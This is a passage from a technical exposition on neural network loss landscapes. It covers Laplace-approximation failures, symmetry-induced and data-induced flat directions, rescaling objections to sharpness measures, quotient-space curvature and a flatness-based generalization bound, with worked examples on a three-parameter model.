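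In the three-parameter model at a = b1 = √2, with input (1,0) and label 2, a step of length t along the generator gives a = √2 + t/√2 and b1 = √2 − t/√2, so the output is 2 − t²/2. With G, the average of t² is 1/δ. For δ = 0.1, the average output is 2 − 5 = −3, although every label is 2, and more data does not help. In the true posterior, the outputs gather around 2 as n grows. Using H instead of G doubles the precision along the generator, because the remaining error adds the curvature found in the section on weight decay, but the average output is still −0.5.

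Straight null directions do not cause this error. If the only input is (1,0), the true posterior of b2 equals its prior, which the Gaussian approximation reproduces.

Schillings, Sprungk and Wacker (2019), in *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation*, prove more generally that when the Hessian is singular, the Gaussian can converge to the true posterior only if the set of best-fitting parameters is flat, like a line or a plane. They also prove that, under a Gaussian prior, it does converge if this set is flat and the loss has a single nondegenerate minimum in the remaining directions. In their counterexample, the loss (x2 − x1²)² is minimized on the parabola x2 = x1², but the Gaussian concentrates around the line x2 = 0.

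*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* attributes a known failure of Bayesian neural networks to this mismatch. In this failure, networks with parameters drawn from the Laplace Gaussian no longer fit the training data. The paper tested small image classifiers on unseen images.

| Dataset | Parameters drawn from the Gaussian | Same Gaussian, linearized network | Diffusion |
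|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

Guessing among ten classes would give about 10% accuracy. The drop is smaller on CIFAR-10, where obtaining meaningful samples required a much narrower prior.

The paper attributes the failure to reparameterizations, a word it also uses for data-induced directions. In one of its experiments, adding training data while keeping the number of parameters fixed reduced the failure. Adding data removes data-induced zeros but not symmetry-induced ones, so the result suggests that data-induced directions matter more than symmetries.

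### Linearizing, or following the curve

The linearized network in the table replaces the output with f(x; θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*). *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (Immer, 2020) explains that this extra approximation helps because using G already turns the network locally into a linear model, so predictions should come from the same model. For squared loss, the Gaussian is the exact posterior of the linearized network, and the Laplace formula with G gives that network's exact evidence.

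Linearization also correctly treats the two sources differently. A symmetry direction adds no uncertainty to any prediction, whereas a data-induced direction adds uncertainty to predictions away from the training inputs. In the three-parameter model trained only on the input (1,0), the variance of the linearized output at that input is 4/(4n + δ), which shrinks with more data, but the variance at (0,1) stays at 2/δ.

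The diffusion method in the table keeps the original network and follows its curved geometry. It takes many small random steps, recomputing G as it moves and stepping only in directions that G does not send to zero. The linearized method corresponds to a single large step. The diffusion therefore also leaves out data-induced null directions, which are a source of uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. Even so, it separated MNIST digits from images of clothing better than the linearized method did, scoring 0.91 against 0.76, where 0.5 is chance.

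A third remedy is to integrate over all the equivalent settings. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* calls this impractical for neural networks in general, but a small known symmetry can allow it. In the three-parameter model with both inputs equally often, the best-fitting settings with positive a have b1 = 2/a and b2 = 0. At each point on this curve, the two constrained directions contribute a Gaussian integral of 2π/n divided by the square root of the pseudo-determinant. Multiplying by the prior density and the length of each small piece of the curve, then adding up the pieces, gives

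½(δ/n)·e^(−2δ)

for large n. The varying pseudo-determinant causes no trouble here because the generator's length cancels from the product. Reversing all the signs gives a second, identical branch, so the full evidence is twice as large.

Discrete symmetries therefore add a constant to the log evidence, although they create no null directions. The sign reversal adds log 2. Reordering a layer of 128 distinct units adds log(128!), or about 496, if the Laplace calculation covers only one ordering. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) criticizes the approximation more broadly for representing only one of the posterior's many peaks. Some of those peaks correspond to different functions, so counting symmetries does not account for them.

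### Does the prior already choose a point?

One reply to the problem of orbits is that the prior removes it. A Gaussian prior with the same variance in every direction acts like weight decay, so its density along a rescaling orbit is highest where a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. The maximum θ* is then a single point on each branch, and the determinant of nH + δI is nonzero.

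Dinh and colleagues objected to using curvature on the grounds that rescaling parameters can raise the Hessian's eigenvalues without changing the function. Smith and Le reply that the prior must be rescaled too, or else the model changes, and that the changes to the Hessian and the prior then cancel in the evidence. *On the error in Laplace approximations of high-dimensional integrals* (2018) states that a linear change of variables leaves the Laplace approximation unchanged, so for any fixed rescaling the cancellation is exact even in that approximation. Smith and Le add in a footnote that other changes of variables can alter the approximation.

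If we instead keep the prior fixed and move along the orbit, the penalty changes. With n/δ = 1,000, the penalty in the three-parameter model with both inputs rises from 7.02 at a = 1 to 7.26 at a = √2. The function is the same at both points, but only a = √2 is near the maximum around which the Laplace formula is valid. The reply works only if training reaches that maximum, and without weight decay, gradient descent may stop anywhere on the orbit.

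At the correct point, the Laplace approximation can be surprisingly good. For the three-parameter model, the formula with the full Hessian gives ½(δ/n)·e^(−2δ), which is exactly the large-n result for one branch. Using G instead of H multiplies the result by √2, because the rescaling direction then has precision δ instead of 2δ. This adds ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 to the log evidence for each rescaling direction, or about 89 for the 256 directions in Kühn and Rosenow's ReLU classifier.

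The exact agreement depends on the number of parameters. If we remove b2 and keep only f(x) = a·b1·x, the full-Hessian formula overestimates one branch by a factor of 1.3 for δ = 0.1, 2.2 for δ = 0.01 and 10 for δ = 0.0001. These factors stay constant as n grows because the width along the orbit depends only on the prior, so the approximation still gives the right dependence of the log evidence on n. The same is true of the parabola of Schillings and colleagues, where the Gaussian prior selects the single point (0,0). The Laplace evidence there stays about 43% too high for large n, and the shape of the approximate posterior remains wrong.

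For rotations between linear layers, the reply fails completely. A rotation does not change the norm of the parameter vector, so the prior density is the same at every point on the orbit. The determinant of nH + δI is then zero, and the full-Hessian estimate of the evidence is infinite. Using G gives a finite number, but only because this approximates a closed circle by a straight line with the prior's width. The correct contribution uses the circle's finite length.

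## What each source means for flatness and generalization

A network generalizes if it performs well on inputs outside its training set. Many researchers expect flat minima to generalize better than sharp ones, and this is a common reason to measure the Hessian of a trained network. Every null direction makes a minimum look flat, but the argument that flat minima generalize better does not apply equally to symmetry-induced and data-induced null directions.

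### The argument for flat minima

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, trace the idea to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. The usual reasoning has three steps:

1. Near a flat minimum, small changes to the parameters barely raise the training loss.
2. Low-precision values are therefore good enough, so the parameters take few bits to describe.
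3. A network that fits many labels with a short description has probably found a real pattern, so it should overfit little.

All null directions satisfy the first step, at least to second order. A symmetry direction also satisfies the second, because we don't need to describe where a setting lies on its orbit. In the three-parameter model, the products a·b1 and a·b2 determine the function, so two numbers can replace three. But this saving is the same for every function the model can compute except the zero function, so it gives no reason to prefer one function to another.

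With redundancy, how much shorter the description gets does depend on the function. Two identical tanh units need only two numbers, their shared input weight and the sum of their output weights, whereas two different units need four. The identical units compute a simpler function, which a one-unit network could also compute. If that function fits many labels, the third step applies to it. Simplicity alone is not enough, because a network whose units all output zero is simpler still but fits only labels of zero.

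Data-induced directions are harder to judge. Suppose the three-parameter model has the single training input (1,0) with label 2. The model fits this example exactly at (2,1,b2) for any b2, and the Hessian's eigenvalues there are always 5, 0 and 0. If the correct output for (0,1) is 0, the loss on that input is 2·b2², which is 0 for b2 = 0 and 50 for b2 = 5. The Hessian is the same in both cases, so no measure computed from it can show which setting generalizes better.

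How much this matters depends on how often new inputs use the direction. If x2 is always zero, it never matters. If x2 is nonzero in 3% of inputs, there is only about a 5% chance that it is zero in all 100 training examples, so a single unused direction usually does little harm. Many unused directions together can do a lot of harm. In linear regression with 100 independent, standard normal inputs and 10 examples, the loss is flat in 90 of the 100 directions, and on average 90% of a new input's squared length lies in them. The argument for flat minima fails here at the third step, because adjusting the other 10 directions can always fit 10 examples, even if the labels are pure noise.

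The number of data-induced zeros may still correlate with generalization. In experiments by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, networks trained on partly random labels tended to have fewer of them.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) gives a different argument, based on margins. At a flat minimum, a classifier keeps its training accuracy when its parameters shift slightly, which suggests that its class boundaries are far from the training points. Data-induced directions are an exception here too. If the sign of the three-parameter model's output decides the class, the boundary is the line b1·x1 + b2·x2 = 0. Its distance from the training input (1,0) is 1 at (2,1,0) but only about 0.1 at (2,1,10), even though the loss and Hessian are the same at both settings.

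### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues showed that a symmetry of ReLU networks, the rescaling of weights, makes three definitions of flatness unreliable.

The first definition is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss rises by less than ε. In the three-parameter model with both training inputs, the loss is below ε when

(a·b1 − 2)² + (a·b2)² < 4ε.

For a fixed a, the settings that satisfy this fill a disc of area 4πε/a² in the plane of b1 and b2. Integrating this area over all positive a gives an infinite volume, because the area grows so quickly as a approaches zero.

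Dinh and colleagues proved that the same happens at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as neither weight matrix is zero. Their proof starts with a small box around the minimum in which the loss stays within the limit. Rescaling moves the box elsewhere without changing the losses in it. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling also changes the box's volume and can make it arbitrarily large.

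If the layers are the same size, rescaling keeps the box's volume the same, but a large enough rescaling moves the box so far that it no longer overlaps its old position. For f(x) = a·b1·x, take the box with a between 1.9 and 2.1 and b1 between 0.9 and 1.1. Doubling a and halving b1 moves it to a between 3.8 and 4.2 and b1 between 0.45 and 0.55. Both boxes have area 0.04, and they do not overlap. Repeating this step gives infinitely many such boxes, and smaller rescalings connect them. All these minima are therefore equally flat when flatness is measured by volume.

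The second definition uses the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or its trace, both of which rescaling can make arbitrarily large. A definition that allows for a few large eigenvalues has the same problem, because shrinking every layer except the smallest, and enlarging the smallest to compensate, raises most of the nonzero eigenvalues together. The number of nonzero eigenvalues that might stay below a chosen value is at most the number of entries in the smallest weight matrix. In a network without biases that has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 units and 10 outputs, that matrix has 300 of the 25,620 weights. Rescaling does not change the number of zero eigenvalues.

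The third definition, ε-sharpness, is based on the largest rise in loss within a distance ε of the minimum. With both training inputs, a step of length 0.1 from (2, 1, 0) raises the loss by at most about 0.013. The setting (20, 0.1, 0) computes the same function, but a step of length 0.1 from it can reach b1 = 0, where the output is always zero and the loss is 1. Dinh and colleagues could not show a similar problem for a version restricted to a random subspace of the parameters.

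For any minimum that generalizes well, there is another that generalizes equally well and is as sharp as we like by the second and third definitions. Sharpness therefore doesn't prove poor generalization, but it may still correlate with it among the minima that training finds. Dinh and colleagues accept that flatter minima have tended to generalize better in experiments. The correlation could survive partly because gradient descent with small steps nearly conserves b1² + b2² − a². Runs that start with small weights therefore all end near the point where the two layers have equal length, which makes their raw curvatures easier to compare.

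### Coordinates and symmetries

Dinh and colleagues also objected that curvature depends on how we write the parameters. At (2,1,0) with both inputs, the curvature along b2 is 2. If we write b2 as 10β and treat β as the parameter, the curvature along β is 200, although the function and the loss do not change.

Kristiadi and colleagues correct this by multiplying the Hessian by the inverse of a metric. A step dβ in the new parameter has squared length 100·dβ² in the original distance, so the metric's entry for β is 100 and the corrected curvature is 200/100 = 2, as before. The ordinary matrix of second derivatives is valid only where the gradient is zero. Elsewhere, the Hessian must include an extra term containing the gradient.

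This correction does not answer the rescaling objection, because a symmetry moves the parameters to a different setting instead of describing the same setting in new coordinates. To make the eigenvalues constant along an orbit, we need a metric that the symmetry preserves, meaning that a small step keeps its length when rescaling carries it to another setting. Ordinary distance does not have this property, because multiplying a by c also multiplies a step da by c. The relative step da/a stays the same, so the metric based on relative steps in the determinant section gave the eigenvalues 4 and 2 everywhere on the orbit.

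### Treating each orbit as a single point

The quotient space removes the orbit altogether. In the three-parameter model, we can use p = a·b1 and q = a·b2 as coordinates wherever the function is not zero. With both training inputs, the loss is

¼(p − 2)² + ¼q².

Both eigenvalues of its Hessian are ½ for every a. The zero eigenvalue caused by rescaling is gone because the quotient space has no direction along the orbit.

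Dong and Cheng build this space for networks with one hidden layer. They call flatness along an orbit "false flatness" and any low curvature that remains in the quotient "intrinsic flatness". The second term can mislead, because they define it by the network's outputs on the training sample. With only the training input (1,0), the loss in the example is ½(p − 2)², and its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0. The zero eigenvalue is in the q direction and is data-induced, so predictions on other inputs can still depend on q.

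Their theory excludes this case by assuming that the only null directions on the training inputs lie along the orbit, but one of their experiments includes it. They trained networks of the form f(x) = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)², which depend on their parameters only through the symmetric matrix Q = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ. When there were fewer training examples than independent entries in Q, different random starting points led to clearly different matrices that all nearly fitted the data.

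Quotient curvature cannot distinguish between such solutions under squared loss, because the output is linear in Q and the Hessian with respect to Q is therefore the same for all of them. With four inputs, for example, Q has 10 independent entries, so six examples would leave at least four zero eigenvalues in this Hessian.

In another experiment, Dong and Cheng used logistic loss, for which the Hessian does vary with Q. The trace of that Hessian tracked the speed at which the loss fell, and did so more consistently than the raw Hessian's condition number (the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue). This is evidence that quotient curvature helps explain training speed, which is a separate question from generalization.

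### Sharpness measures for transformers

Attention layers have much larger symmetry groups than ReLU layers. *Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) suggests that this is why earlier studies found little correlation between flatness and generalization in transformers. Existing "adaptive" measures account for rescaling of individual weights, but not for attention's invertible-matrix symmetries.

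For a layer with a single head of full width d, these symmetries account for 2d² of the 4d² parameters, or half. If H heads divide the width equally, the share falls to 1/(2H), or roughly 4% in the earlier example with 12 heads. Zhao and colleagues note that the heads can also be reordered, but this symmetry is discrete and adds no null directions.

Da Silva and colleagues measure the largest rise in the training loss along geodesics of limited length. A geodesic is a path that is straight under a given metric, here one that the symmetry preserves. Each geodesic starts perpendicular to the symmetry's orbit.

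The three-parameter model shows how a geodesic differs from an ordinary straight line. This example uses only a and b1, with a·b1 = 2 and label 2, and measures steps relative to the size of each weight. Along a geodesic, each weight then changes at a constant percentage rate. Following a geodesic for half a unit of time at 100% growth multiplies each weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the output rises to 5.44 and the loss to 5.9. An ordinary straight step with the same initial velocity multiplies each weight by 1.5 and gives a loss of only 3.1. Both methods respect the symmetry, because each gives the same loss from every starting point on the orbit. The two losses differ only in terms beyond second order, which the Hessian at the minimum does not capture.

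With a first-order approximation of the geodesics, the method reduces to the existing adaptive measures. Da Silva and colleagues found that the higher-order terms were crucial for recovering the correlation with generalization. On large vision transformers and language models, they report a stronger correlation than any they had previously seen, which supports their view that uncorrected symmetries had hidden it. However, the measure still uses only the training loss, so moving along a data-induced direction in which that loss is constant does not increase the measure.

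### The choice of metric

Requiring a symmetry to preserve the metric rules out many metrics but leaves more than one. Da Silva and colleagues compare choosing among the remaining metrics to preconditioning, in which an optimizer rescales a gradient before taking a step. In the three-parameter model with the function 2·x1, three possible metrics give different eigenvalues on the quotient space.

| Lengths measured by | Both inputs | Only (1,0) |
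|---|---|---|
| Steps in p and q | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| Steps relative to the size of the weights | 4 and 2 | 8 and 0 |
| Changes in the training outputs | 1 and 1 | 1, and one undefined |

With both inputs, the trace is 1, 6 or 2, depending on the metric, but the rank is always 2. With only the input (1,0), the rank is 1.

The last row uses the metric of Dong and Cheng, in which the squared length of a step v is vᵀGv, the average squared change in the training outputs. At an exact fit under squared loss, H equals G, so every eigenvalue on the quotient space is 1. The trace then equals the rank, and there are no differences in curvature to compare.

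It also gives length zero to any data-induced null direction, so one eigenvalue is undefined when (1,0) is the only input. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that metrics based on a network's outputs are singular when the network has too many parameters, and that researchers usually deal with this by adding damping. But damping adds a multiple of the identity to the metric, which brings back ordinary distance, and rescaling does not preserve ordinary distance. For example, with both inputs and damping of 1, the trace is 1.05 at a = 1 and 1.38 at a = 2.

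The choice of metric can reverse a flatness ranking. With the single training input (1,0), every function 2·x1 + q·x2 fits exactly. Measured by steps in p and q, the trace is 1 for all of them. Measured by relative steps, it is 8 + q², so functions with small q look flatter. Multiplying the first metric by 1 + q² gives another metric that rescaling preserves. Under that metric the trace is 1/(1 + q²), so functions with large q look flatter. The training data contain no information about q, so they give no reason to prefer any of these rankings.

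### From curvature to test error

Even with the symmetries removed, low curvature implies good generalization only under further assumptions. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) states sufficient assumptions and proves a bound on the test error. It fixes a metric on the quotient space and defines "quotient flatness", F, as the trace of the Hessian there, so a larger F means a sharper minimum, despite the name.

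The first result relates F to stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η and batches of B examples. Near an exact fit under squared loss, one step multiplies a small displacement by I − ηA, where A is the average over the batch of one rank-one matrix per example. Suppose that, averaged over batches, these steps never increase the squared length of a displacement. Adding up this condition over a full set of perpendicular directions gives

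2·E[tr A] ≥ η·E[tr A²],

where E is the average over batches. The left-hand side is 2F, and E[tr A²] is at least F²/B. It follows that

F ≤ 2B/η.

In the three-parameter model, if we measure lengths by steps in p and q, F is 1 and training with batches of one example is stable up to a learning rate of η = 2. The bound is also 1 at that learning rate, so it is tight in this case.

Miyagawa tested the bound on a ReLU network with 4 inputs and 10 hidden units, using 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The stability condition held in 11 of them, and all 11 satisfied the bound. Since the bound is a theorem, this result mainly checks the calculation. The network had 50 parameters, 10 rescaling symmetries and 25 training examples, so at least 15 null directions remained after quotienting out the symmetries. The stability check excluded these directions because it covered only those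 that affect the training outputs.

The theorem also concerns gradient steps on the quotient space, whereas ordinary training takes steps in the raw parameters, and a bound for one kind of step does not automatically apply to the other. For example, at a = 4 with both inputs, full-batch gradient descent becomes unstable above a learning rate of about 0.25 in the raw parameters, but above 4 in the coordinates p and q.

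#### How the proof reaches new inputs

The next result uses the fact that the first layer multiplies its weights by the inputs. If the output responds only weakly to those weights, it also responds weakly to small changes in the inputs. Miyagawa proves that the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the input is at most

(Λ²C²/ρ²)·F.

Here Λ is the largest factor by which the first layer can stretch an input, ρ is the length of the shortest training input, and C relates the metric to ordinary distance in the first layer's weights.

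In the three-parameter model trained only on (1,0), we can rescale each exact fit so that a = 1. The squared input gradient is then 4 + q². If we measure lengths by steps in p and q, then F, C and ρ all equal 1, Λ² is 4 + q², and the bound is exact. But the curvature is the same for every q, so only the size of the first layer's weights distinguishes functions with small q from those with large q.

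Miyagawa bounds the error on new inputs by assuming that most of them lie within a distance ε of a training input, and that not too many cluster around any one training input. The bound also requires the correct function to change at a limited rate and the network to be linear plus a constant near each training input. The expected squared error is then at most a multiple of ε² times the sum of the smoothness bound and the squared rate limit, plus a term for inputs farther than ε from every training input.

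The distance assumption limits the harm from data-induced directions. Suppose (0,1) is as common as (1,0) among new inputs and the correct function is 2·x1. The two inputs are √2 apart, so ε must exceed √2 for the single training input to cover both. With ε just above √2, the bound is about 32 + 4q², while the true expected squared error is q²/2. At q = 0, the network makes no errors, but the bound is still about 32.

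In Miyagawa's experiment, every test input lay within 0.15 of one of the 25 training inputs, so the distance assumption held by design. Of 32 networks, 28 fitted the training data closely, and all 28 satisfied the bound. Miyagawa did not test inputs far from the training data, where data-induced directions can matter most. Miyagawa also notes that the proof does not cover the residual term that cross-entropy adds, and that the evidence for deep networks is limited.

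### Where the quotient breaks down

The quotient Hessian requires a smooth quotient space, so Dong and Cheng leave out parameter settings with silent, duplicated or otherwise redundant units. If these are included, the quotient space consists of smooth pieces of different dimensions joined together. Transformers need a similar restriction. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* finds a smooth quotient space only on a generic set of regular parameters.

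The problem appears in the three-parameter model when a = 0, because the output is then zero for every b1 and b2. Rescaling changes the length of the vector (b1, b2) but not its direction, so each direction has its own orbit. Infinitely many points of the quotient space therefore represent the same function.

The coordinates p and q merge all these points into one, but they also hide the saddle point at (0,1,0) in the example from the section on redundant units, where the only training input is (0,1) with label 1. The loss in these coordinates is ½(q − 1)², which has slope −1 at the saddle point's position, q = 0, so it is no longer a critical point.

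This is a serious gap, because redundancy fits the argument for flat minima better than symmetry or missing data does. The learning coefficient from the previous section does not require a smooth quotient space. It is 1.25 for the two identical tanh units, which together compute 2·tanh(x), and 1.5 when one unit computes the whole function and the other is silent with input weight 3. Both are below the value of 2 for a network whose four parameters all affect the output independently, so the learning coefficient does detect the simpler function. The two values differ because it also depends on how the network represents that function at a given parameter setting.
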